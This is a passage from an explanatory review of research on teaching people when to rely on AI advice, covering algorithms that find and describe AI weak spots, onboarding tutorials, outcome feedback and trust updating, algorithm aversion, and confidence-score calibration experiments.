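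IntegrAI needs two records of human behaviour on cases with known answers. The first shows how accurate people are when they work alone. The second shows when people rely on the AI before any training, which gives their prior. The algorithm then scores a region by its gain, the number of errors people would avoid there by following the region's advice instead of their current habits.

Suppose there are 100 photographs of highways at night. The AI is right about 50 of them, and people working alone are right about 80. If people always follow the AI, they make 50 errors, and advising them to ignore it would cut that to 20. If they already ignore it, the advice changes nothing. The AI is equally inaccurate in both cases, but people need the lesson only if they have been following it.

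Each region is a neighbourhood around a point in the embedding space, with a radius and a set of weights that make some dimensions count more than others. For the photographs, IntegrAI uses embeddings that place images and text in the same space, so that images close together should share a description. Each region must fall within a size range, most of its cases must have the same right action, and its gain must exceed a minimum. The algorithm adds regions one at a time and scores each new one against the user's prior as corrected by the earlier regions.

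A language model then writes the description:

1. The model receives captions for 15 random cases from inside the region and 5 from outside it, and produces a first description.
2. The algorithm looks for counterexamples. One is the outside case that best fits the description, and the other is the inside case that fits it worst.
3. The model receives the counterexamples along with the earlier cases and writes a new description. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for several rounds.

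Mozannar and colleagues show how counterexamples can improve a description, using a region of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of traffic, because captions mention cars only when they are present. One counterexample was a night-time city street full of cars. After two rounds, the description specified an uncongested highway. In a separate test on images that all contained apples, the model wrote "fruit" when given only cases from inside the region and "apple" when also given cases from outside.

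A simulated user spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs made errors on 17.8% of new cases when it followed advice for ten regions found by IntegrAI, and on about 19% when any of three other methods found the regions. On three other datasets, IntegrAI did about as well as the best alternative.

The regions themselves were less convincing. The researchers simulated AIs and people with known strengths and weaknesses, such as an AI that is good in daytime and bad on highways, and measured how well the algorithm's regions matched the true ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, IntegrAI scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on three datasets. The other methods did no better overall. Regions can therefore reduce errors when a computer calculates exactly which cases belong to them, but still not match any group that a trainee, who has only the description, would recognise.

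### Which groups are worth teaching

Onboarding with IntegrAI helped people detect traffic lights but did not help them answer test questions with GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They first asked whether language models' errors form groups that are worth teaching at all, and defined two measures to judge a group:

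coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 40 of those errors fall in a group of 100 cases. The group's coverage is 40 ÷ 200, or 20%, and its error ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. The table compares this group with a narrower and a broader one.

| Group | Cases | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
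|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.00 |
| Medium | 100 | 40 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Broad | 700 | 160 | 80% | 0.30 |

A warning about the narrow group would be accurate but almost never useful. A warning about the broad group would cover most of the errors, but the model is nearly as reliable on that group as it is overall (its overall ratio is 0.25), so the warning would mostly make users more cautious.

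Neither measure takes the user into account. The model is still right 60% of the time in the medium group, so a warning helps only users who would be right more often on their own. IntegrAI's gain captures this, but calculating it requires data on what people do.

Stringham and colleagues considered a group of questions worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one in three wrong. They looked for such groups using the questions' existing labels, such as school subject. On the health questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, two subjects met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and covered 36.7% of its errors. On the mathematics questions, all five subjects met it, so the only useful lesson there is that GPT-3.5 is unreliable at this kind of mathematics.

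Teachable groups therefore existed, so the researchers tested whether automatic methods could find them. They ran several methods on the errors of five language models and used another model to score how well the descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its scores agreed closely with a human judge's. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, all the wrong answers and ask it to describe what they had in common. It scored between 3.5 and 4.5 in five of seven comparisons and about 3 in the other two.

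The difference between a 3 and a 4 matters to a trainee because, as Stringham and colleagues found, descriptions scoring 3 often left out something important and were sometimes misleading. One known weakness was multiplying and dividing fractions. A description that mentioned multiplying or dividing a mix of fractions and whole numbers scored 4. Another, which mentioned complex fraction arithmetic and "especially addition and subtraction", scored 2 and would have pointed users to the wrong operations.

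The test also gave several methods, including IntegrAI, the number of groups to find, which a designer would not normally know. The score measures only whether a method found the known groups, so it does not penalize false warnings, which would teach users to reject good advice.

### Do stronger models leave less to teach?

Stringham and colleagues also compared models on MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each one requires. GPT-3.5 had five groups of problems worth teaching users about, containing 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, containing 11.2%. Even a user who recognized every problem in that one group and solved it correctly herself would avoid only about a ninth of GPT-4o's errors. The other errors were spread across skills at which GPT-4o was right more than two thirds of the time.

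Earlier evidence also supports this. Mozannar and colleagues hoped to use a real question-answering model in their 2021 study and chose one of the best then available. They sorted its errors by topic, passage length, question type and similarity, and found only a few small weak areas. One cluster of questions was clearly harder for the model, but they could find no theme in it, so they built a simulated AI with clear weaknesses instead.

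Some of the decline comes from the fixed threshold. As a model's overall error rate falls, fewer groups will exceed an error rate of one third, even if the model still has relative weaknesses. A model that is wrong on 2% of cases overall and 15% of cases in one group is more than seven times as likely to fail in that group, but the group's error ratio is only 0.18. Stringham and colleagues suggest lower thresholds for very accurate models and for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis. They also left out one mathematical skill with 0% accuracy because its error ratio would have distorted the comparison, although a group that a model always gets wrong is the easiest to justify teaching.

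Sorting problems by school skill misses weaknesses that cut across skills, such as a tendency to fail on long problems, so GPT-4o may have had teachable weaknesses that this method could not show. MathCAMPS also covers only mathematics up to the eighth grade, so a stronger model's weaknesses may lie in harder tasks that it doesn't test but that people will use the model for. The models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence of a trend than of how current systems perform.

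Weaknesses may also be harder to find in a strong model. Stringham and colleagues expected one prominent group to be easier to identify than five, but the simple prompting method scored 3.00 on GPT-4o's single group and 3.67 on GPT-3.5's five. A more accurate model also gives a designer fewer errors to study. If it is wrong on 2% of cases, a thousand labelled cases contain only about twenty errors, which is a small number for identifying several patterns.

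A strong model may also outperform the user even in its weakest area, and then a warning about that area would not help her.

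## Do tutorials built from examples improve decisions?

The simulated users described above learned by a rule the researchers chose, but real users may miss the point of an example, or understand it but ignore it. Experiments with people have found one clear gain in team accuracy, on a task where the AI and its users were about equally good. On exam questions, where the AI was much better than its users, the same kind of tutorial made no measurable difference. Researchers disagree about whether team accuracy was the right measure.

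### What a lesson looks like

Suppose an AI detects traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, and its designers have found that it does badly on empty highways at night. In the version that Mozannar and colleagues used in 2023, a lesson on this region goes as follows:

1. The trainee sees a photograph from the region along with the AI's answer. She decides whether it contains a traffic light, or presses a button to use the AI's answer.
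2. She learns whether she was right and whether the AI was right.
3. She reads that the photograph belongs to a larger group, with a short description of the group, the accuracy of people and of the AI on it, and advice to use or ignore the AI there. She can also browse other photographs from the group.
4. After the last lesson, she repeats every lesson she got wrong, as users of language-learning apps do.

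The 2021 version had no repeats, and trainees had to write the rule themselves, using the two contrasting cases and the typical words described earlier. Mozannar and colleagues took the feedback and the written rule from education research, hoping that writing would make people reflect on each lesson and remember it.

### When users write their own rules

In the 2021 experiment, 150 online workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers had deleted a supporting sentence from each passage so workers would sometimes need help. Their simulated AI was always right on some of eleven topics, such as musicians or films, and always wrong on the others. Its wrong answers were plausible, such as an incorrect date when the question asked for a date.

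Fifty workers took nine lessons, each on a different topic. Another fifty answered nine questions with feedback, wrote down what they had learned, and looked at nine more examples. The researchers chose this group's examples with LIME, a tool that highlights the words that most influenced an AI's answer, and left out the contrasting cases and the typical words. The last fifty had no lessons. Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback, and the AI was right on seven of them.

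For each test question, workers could answer themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. The two taught groups could not see the AI's answer, so they had to decide from what they had learned about the AI. Their own rules stayed on the screen, so they did not have to remember them. The untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and include partial credit for answers that share some words with the right one.

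| | Full lessons | LIME lessons | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions workers left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

Workers with full lessons scored about the same overall as workers with none. The untaught workers had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers, which they could check against the passage, and the lessons may have made up for that. But no group had neither the lessons nor the AI's answers, so the experiment can't show how much the lessons added.

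Taught workers did significantly better than untaught ones on the questions they answered themselves, and significantly worse on those they left to the AI. Mozannar and colleagues point out that untaught workers who had reached the same answer as the AI could leave the question to it to save effort. This would raise their group's score on the questions it left to the AI, so the second comparison is less informative than it looks.

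Workers had plenty of room to improve. A worker who left every question to the AI would have scored 47. One who knew exactly which topics the AI was good at would have left it the seven questions it got right and answered the other eight herself. If she had scored about 58 on those eight, as the untaught workers did on the questions they answered themselves, she would have got about 77 overall.

Half of the taught workers did not learn the intended lessons. Because the researchers had built the AI, they knew the correct rules, which were that it was good or bad at particular topics. They read the workers' rules without looking at the test scores and judged that 25 of the 50 workers had drawn the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question. For example, one rule was that the AI is "good at people", when the topic was musicians.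 The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. Significantly fewer workers in the LIME group, 14 of 50, drew the right lessons.

Workers who drew the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, against 53.5 for those who didn't. The researchers could not randomly assign who understood the lessons, so this gap may partly reflect how carefully people read. Careful readers probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly. Consistent with this explanation, the two groups scored almost the same on questions they left to the AI (53.4 and 50.0), where the right rules should have helped most, and differed more on questions they answered themselves (73.9 and 60.6).

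Even workers with the right rules often failed to use them. The AI was either always right or always wrong on a topic, so a worker who consistently applied correct rules would have scored close to 100 on the questions she left to it, except on the two topics the lessons skipped. These workers scored 53.4, so the AI got wrong about half of the questions they left to it. Some may have struggled to match a new passage to a topic. Pressing the button was also less work than reading the passage.

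### When the rules come ready-made

In their 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues removed the step that half of the workers had failed. IntegrAI, the algorithm described earlier, found the regions and wrote the descriptions, and the AIs were real models. All participants, including those who had no lessons, first read a card about the AI. The card for the traffic-light task listed average accuracies of 78% for the AI and 72% for people, along with the AI's accuracy on a few broad groups of images, such as 62% on those with one to four traffic lights. The experiment therefore tests what the lessons add to a good written description of the AI.

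Each condition had about 50 participants, recruited online. They judged 20 images or answered 15 exam questions per condition. The exam questions came from MMLU, and the AI was GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. Some participants also saw recommendations during the test. Whenever a case fell into a known region, the screen showed the region's description and advised them to use or ignore the AI. The table shows the average accuracy.

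| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, after practice and feedback without descriptions | 80.4% | not tested |

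The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in every 20 images. The difference was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons (p = 0.042). The standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 9 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Taught participants also took about 6 seconds per image instead of 8.

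Taught participants pressed the button to use the AI's answer more often, for 25.5% of images compared with 16.5%. That alone can't explain the gain in accuracy, because people and the AI were about equally accurate on this task, so following the AI on more images picked at random would have left accuracy roughly unchanged. The participants had become better either at telling when to follow the AI or at finding traffic lights in blurred photographs. The second is possible because the lessons also gave them practice at the task, with feedback.

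To help separate these explanations, one group practised on examples with feedback but saw no descriptions of the regions or advice about them, and the regions were chosen by a different method. This group scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the untaught group. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task was not the only cause of the gain. But the practice group's score fell between those of the untaught and fully taught groups, and its 2.2-point gap from the fully taught group is well within the range of chance. The experiment shows that the full lessons helped on this task, but not how much the descriptions contributed.

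The participants' own accounts give a little support to the idea that they had learned the regions. In what they call an informal analysis, Mozannar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare how taught and untaught participants said they made their decisions. Its summary linked the taught group with outside factors such as the type of road and the presence of cars, the kind of detail the descriptions mentioned.

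Adding recommendations to the lessons did not help. Participants who saw recommendations after the lessons used the button for 66.5% of images, compared with 25.5% after the lessons alone, but their accuracy was lower, at 79.9%.

On the exam questions, the lessons made no significant difference (74.4% against 75.0%), but the sample was too small to rule out an effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 points worse to 4 points better. Participants who saw recommendations without lessons scored 69.8%, which suggests harm, but the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.10). They also took six seconds longer per question.

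Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the lessons didn't help. The first is that GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants. Someone who is right 53% of the time should override the AI only on groups of questions where it does worse than that. On those groups, the error ratio defined earlier is above 0.89, far higher than the threshold of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used to pick out groups worth teaching. The researchers deliberately included five subjects in which GPT-3.5 was much weaker than usual, but the participants may have found those subjects hard too.

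The second reason is that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that it could not answer the question. This warned participants about that particular question, so a general rule about the subject added little. These warnings would also explain why people who used the AI without lessons did slightly better than the AI alone.

### Teaching people what the AI knows

When an AI is much better than its users, lessons about when to override it help little. Users might gain more by learning what the AI has learned. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* tried this with fake hotel reviews, which people are bad at spotting. A simple model that weighs individual words correctly classified 86% of 320 reviews after training on 1,280 other real and fake reviews of Chicago hotels. The word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of particular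 places in it.

The researchers built two kinds of tutorial and tested them in three preregistered experiments, each with 480 online workers. One was a list of guidelines drawn from scientific papers, for example that fake reviews use more superlatives and say less about the layout of the room. The other had workers judge ten reviews. After judging each one, they saw the right answer and the model's prediction, with the words that most influenced the model highlighted in green for genuine and red for fake.

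In the first experiment, workers then judged 20 new reviews without any help. Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60%. All five versions led to higher accuracy than no training, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and for a set of ten random reviews. The versions with reviews chosen by algorithms did no better than the random set, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People also misjudged what had helped them. Nine in ten workers who had both the guidelines and chosen examples called the tutorial useful, the highest share for any version, but they were not significantly more accurate than untrained workers.

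An earlier round of interviews with 16 students suggests why so little carried over. All 12 who had seen examples were puzzled about why particular words suggested a review was fake, and 7 of them resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. Some made up theories, such as that nobody would bother to write a long fake review. The students who had read guidelines recalled a couple of them but said there were too many to remember. The researchers concluded that a tutorial should explain why a word matters, which their highlights did not do.

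In the second experiment, all workers took the tutorial, and some also got help during the test. Highlighted words raised accuracy from about 60% to above 70%, and adding the model's predictions did not raise it significantly further. The workers who saw the predictions could have scored about 86% by copying them.

The third experiment showed highlights to all workers but gave only some of them a tutorial. Tutorials improved accuracy for all three kinds of highlight, which is the clearest evidence that these tutorials taught workers something. Even so, trained workers reached only about 70% accuracy. People also learned more from the simple model than from BERT, a neural network that was more accurate (91%) but highlighted words that were less helpful to them.

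These tutorials teach people how to do the task more than when to trust the AI. The model happened to classify all ten of the chosen reviews correctly, so workers learned its tendencies without ever seeing it make a mistake. That gave them reason to overestimate it. The researchers thought the tutorials had failed to establish the right level of trust, and recommended that future ones show the model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

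### Asking users to predict failures

Stringham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the result on exam questions, that the lessons worked but didn't change team accuracy. A user may know that GPT-3.5 is weak on a subject but still accept its answer because she doesn't know the correct one, so her final answers would be the same as before the lessons. The researchers therefore measured whether users can predict when the model will fail, which doesn't require knowing the answer.

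A later study reused the exam questions and the automatically generated descriptions from the 2023 study. Twenty participants recorded for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then took lessons on the model's strengths and weaknesses and repeated the questions in a different order. Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time. The average improvement was large relative to the variation between people (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). Participants without a graduate background in computer science gained 20 points, and those with one gained 11.

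The study's design weakens this result. It had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers first tried online workers, but in two pilots with six people each they found nonsensical explanations and misunderstood instructions. Even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of the six. The 2023 study recruited from the same website, so it may have had a similar problem if most online workers can't follow such a lesson, although it screened participants with attention checks.

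The scoring may also have exaggerated the improvement. Stringham and colleagues appear to have counted a response as correct if it followed from the lessons, whether or not GPT-3.5 got that question wrong. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the taught descriptions, and the expected response to them seems to have been "uncertain". Participants scored 0% on these questions before the lessons, when they could not know which subjects the lessons would cover, and 63% afterwards. If these made up a quarter of the questions, they alone would add about 16 points to the average score, most of the gain the study reports.

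The results by subject show more directly what people learned. The share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on general facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, and nearly all the subjects that improved appeared by name in the descriptions. On four subjects that the descriptions did not mention, predictions got worse:

| Subject | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
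| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Before the lessons, participants expected the model to fail on 16 of the questions about moral scenarios, and afterwards on only 3. In that subject the lessons seem to have taught misplaced trust. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied a description of one subject to a related one. For instance, they had read that the model does well on questions about sociology, and may have assumed the same of moral scenarios. The opposite happened with statistics and machine learning, where participants may have applied a warning about mathematics too widely and become less willing to use the AI.

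### Team accuracy or failure prediction?

A user can get better at predicting when an AI will fail without the two of them becoming more accurate as a team. Suppose an AI gets 65 of 80 questions right in its strong subjects and 8 of 20 in its weak one, for 73% overall. A tutorial teaches a user to recognise the weak subject perfectly, so she answers those 20 questions herself. She gets only 7 right, because the subject is hard for her too. She now predicts the AI's failures as well as the tutorial can teach her to, but team accuracy has dropped from 73% to 72%. If she could look up the answers in a textbook and get 18 of the 20 right, team accuracy would be 83%.

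Most of these experiments let people choose only between their own answer and the AI's. At work, people can often ask a colleague, run another test or postpone a decision, so knowing that the AI is likely to be wrong helps them even if they can't do better alone. Team accuracy in a two-option experiment will understate the value of lessons in such settings. It is the right measure when the user must choose immediately between her own judgment and the AI's, as a driver does at a junction.

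People who can predict an AI's failures may still not act on what they know. In the 2021 experiment, workers wrote correct rules and had them on the screen during the test, but still let the AI answer many questions on topics where it always failed. They might have done well on a test that asked them to predict the AI's errors. Prediction scores also depend on how often the AI is right. If it is right 80% of the time, someone who predicts success on every question scores 80% without knowing anything about where it fails. Researchers therefore need to report separately how often users foresee failures and how often they predict failures that don't happen.

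Asking users to predict when the AI will fail is the better way to test whether they learned a tutorial's lessons, while measuring the accuracy of users and the AI together in a realistic setting better shows whether those lessons were worth teaching. Researchers need both measures to distinguish a tutorial that taught nothing from one that taught something users could not apply.

Researchers can also break team accuracy down by how people's answers changed between their first guess and their final decision. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, reports an overall accuracy of 81.7%, while the people alone got slightly more than a third of the answers right. Most of the success came from people who were wrong at first and switched to a correct AI answer. A smaller number abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Researchers could compare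 these two counts before and after a tutorial to see whether it reduced the bad switches, the good ones or both, much as they can with RAIR and RSR.

The studies also need to be larger. Judging by the spread of scores in the 2023 exam experiment, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a four-point gain in team accuracy, nearly three times as many as took part.

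## What do users learn from being told whether the AI was right?

Unlike the tutorials described so far, outcome feedback does not depend on a designer who already knows where the AI fails. A user who learns the right answer after each decision can build her own mental model of the AI and may notice a weakness that the designer missed. But she sees cases in whatever order they arrive and has to work out for herself what the AI's failures have in common.

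### Updating after each case

Psychologists often model this kind of learning with a rule that Rescorla and Wagner proposed in 1972 to explain Pavlovian conditioning. After each outcome, the learner moves her estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far she moves her trust toward that outcome.

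Suppose the gardener starts by thinking that her app is right 70% of the time, and her learning rate is 0.2. If the app gets its first plant wrong, her estimate falls to 0.7 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.7), or 56%. A second error takes it to 45%, and four right answers then raise it to 77%. If the four right answers come first, her estimate rises to 88% and the two errors then lower it to 56%. The app gets four of the six plants right in both cases, but her final estimates differ by 21 percentage points. The order matters because a constant learning rate gives more weight to recent answers. The latest plant makes up 20% of her estimate, and the first of the six makes up less than 7%.

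Early errors weigh more heavily if her learning rate falls quickly, as it would if she made up her mind after a few plants. The table compares three ways of updating. In the running average, her initial 70% has the same weight as results from four earlier plants.

| How the gardener updates | Two errors first | Two errors last |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate of 0.2 | 77% | 56% |
| Running average | 68% | 68% |
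| Learning rate starts at 0.4 and halves each time | 45% | 84% |

The running average is the best of the three if the app never changes. A constant rate is better if the developer keeps updating the app, because users can then learn little about the current version from old results.

Early errors can also harm a user who later recovers from them. Suppose the gardener has the constant learning rate and accepts the app's answer only when her estimate is above 60%. If the errors come first, she accepts one wrong answer and then rejects two right ones while her estimate is still low. If she could learn the right answer only by following the app, she would stop following it after the first error and never find out that the error wasn't typical.

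The rule also fits the speed-dating experiments. Users start from the stated accuracy, then move their estimate towards the score they see the model achieve. If α is 0.6, for example, a 35-point gap between people who read "60%" and people who read "95%" shrinks to 14 points once both see the same score. Yin and colleagues found that the effect of stated accuracy weakened in a similar way.

To improve her discrimination, the gardener needs a separate estimate of the AI's accuracy for each kind of plant, and she can update each estimate only when she meets a plant of that kind. If one plant in ten is a seedling, she has to check about fifty plants to see five seedlings. She also has to realise that the AI's accuracy depends on whether the plant is a seedling, not on the colour of its leaves or the time of day.

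### Simple and complicated error boundaries

How hard it is to learn when an AI fails depends on the AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game in which online workers inspected objects on a factory line and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. The workers could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while the button earned nothing. Workers saw the result after every object. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so skill at inspection didn't help, and workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

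The researchers called the line between Marvin's successes and failures its error boundary, and built several. With the simplest one, Marvin was wrong about every object with two particular features, such as being small and circular, and right about everything else. On average, workers got closer to the best possible play over the rounds.

One worker's record shows how uneven this learning could be. Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After accepting a wrong answer about a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on those. She then lost money on small blue circles several times before she learned to override those too. Later she accepted Marvin's answer on a small red circle again and lost money. She seemed to realise only then that colour was irrelevant, and she made few mistakes from about the 45th round. The researchers inferred her reasoning from her choices,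 but her first rule looks too narrow, like some of the rules that Mozannar and colleagues' trainees wrote after their lessons. People can also form rules that are too broad, such as distrusting Marvin on all small shapes.

Workers earned less when the AI, Marvin, failed on two unrelated combinations, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also did worse when the objects had more visible features, because each error then had more possible explanations.

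In other versions of the game, the boundaries were less reliable. In some, Marvin was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects in his error region but never wrong outside it. Workers still improved, but more slowly. In another, he was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside it. Workers in that version barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice even late in the game.

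The payoffs may explain part of this last result. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the region earns 4 cents each time if Marvin is never wrong there, but an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) if Marvin is wrong 15% of the time. A worker who had learned the boundary perfectly might still have preferred the button, which never lost money, and the researchers would have counted that as a wrong choice. Each group also had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the worst-scoring quarter to remove careless participants, which may have removed some people who tried to learn the boundary and failed.

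Bansal and colleagues concluded that when developers choose between models, they should consider how easily users can learn each model's errors, and that a slightly less accurate model may work better in a team with a person. They did not test that trade-off directly. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of work on explainable AI, makes the same suggestion. In one study it describes, researchers planted faults in AIs that fought simulated battles. One AI stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this fault could choose when to use the AI, and could lure the enemy out of that corner to avoid triggering it.

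Real AIs are more likely to resemble the version of Marvin whose errors workers could not learn to predict. The language models that Stringham and colleagues studied were often right in the groups where they were weak and sometimes wrong elsewhere. Someone who checks such a model's answers will see errors but may not see a pattern in them.

### When people see an algorithm make mistakes

People who can't tell where an AI fails still have to decide whether to use it at all, and seeing it fail can put them off even when it is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) showed this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of a set of real past applicants and predicted how well each had done compared with their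 classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned how accurate each was. Another saw the model's predictions and the true results. A third saw both their own predictions and the model's, and the last saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus on ten new applicants. The bonus paid a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

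The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. But people who had seen its predictions were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the last study chose between the model and another participant.

Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the updating rule, this means a higher learning rate for an algorithm's errors than for a person's. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time and a colleague 70%. If a user learns equally from her colleague's successes and errors, her estimate of his accuracy settles at around 70%. If her learning rate is 0.1 for the algorithm's successes and 0.3 for its errors,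 her estimate of its accuracy settles at around 57%. She will keep preferring the worse forecaster however much feedback she gets, because she gives the algorithm's errors too much weight.

Participants in these studies had to choose one forecaster for all ten applicants. The studies therefore show how feedback changes people's general willingness to use an algorithm, but not whether they learned which of its predictions to trust. Many people at work similarly have to decide whether to adopt a tool before they decide when to believe it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up paper by the same researchers, cites a survey of 240 firms. Many of the firms did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer forecasting errors.

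More recent evidence from generative AI shows a milder reaction. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) asked 577 American adults to guess whether an AI tool would succeed at each of ten attempts to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Participants saw the result after each guess. Depending on the participant, the tool failed on one, three or five of the ten attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

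Participants then bid money to use the tool on each of several new diagrams, knowing they would win 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly from their prompt. The researchers picked a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. The best strategy was therefore to bid what they thought using the tool was worth.

Participants bid an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to do as well as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants bid less than the tool's record justified, and their bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, rather than 20. Some of the caution was reasonable, because success also depended on how well they wrote the prompt, and they may have disliked the risk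 of losing money.

The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, because people expect a machine to get easy tasks right. People did bid less on average after seeing errors on simple diagrams (23 cents against 25), but the difference was small and not significant. An exploratory analysis found a clear effect only among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, and only after five errors. These comparisons average over all the new diagrams, so they can't show whether people learned where the tool fails. That would require checking whether those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid less on simple ones in particular.

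### Taking confidence scores at face value

If an AI's confidence score is informative, users don't need to work out which features identify the hard cases, but they do need to know what the score means. An overconfident system may be right only 70% of the time when its score is 90%.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) show how people use misleading confidence scores when they get no training. They gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label matched the result on eight puzzles (right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence), was misleading on seven, and was medium on the other five.

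The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. Participants tended to accept wrong answers labeled high confidence and reject right answers labeled low confidence.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between good and bad scoring systems, because Fregosi and colleagues sorted individual answers by whether the confidence label turned out to fit. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is sometimes wrong with high confidence, so some of its answers would count as miscalibrated under this method. The puzzles also differed between the two sets, and everyone saw them in the same order. The study does show that people follow the labels. Across the fifteen puzzles with a high or low label, the label fit only eight times, so participants who got feedback would have been right to learn to ignore it.

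Participants rated the AI slightly more useful on the puzzles with matching labels (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the mismatch on the other puzzles but couldn't explain it. Alternatively, some puzzles may simply have made the AI's help look more valuable. Either way, participants still followed the labels.

### Learning to correct a confidence score

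Feedback can teach people to correct a score like this. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 online participants fifty trials each. In each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants couldn't check the claim by looking, and the AI was right exactly half the time. They could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

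Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI. The four versions' confidence scores were equally informative, and someone who knew the right cut-off could have told 97% of the time whether the AI was right. The table shows each version's median confidence score when the AI was right and when it was wrong, calculated from the researchers' settings. It also shows participants' accuracy at the beginning and end.

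| Version | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident and underconfident versions ended up as accurate as those with the standard one. Participants got better at telling when the AI was right from when it was wrong. With the standard version, they at first judged the AI right on 72% of the trials where it was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. By the end, the figures were 90% and 18%, which raises d′, a measure of this ability, from about 0.6 to 2.2.

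Li and Steyvers explain the learning with an extended version of the updating rule. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the user's own estimate that the AI is right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

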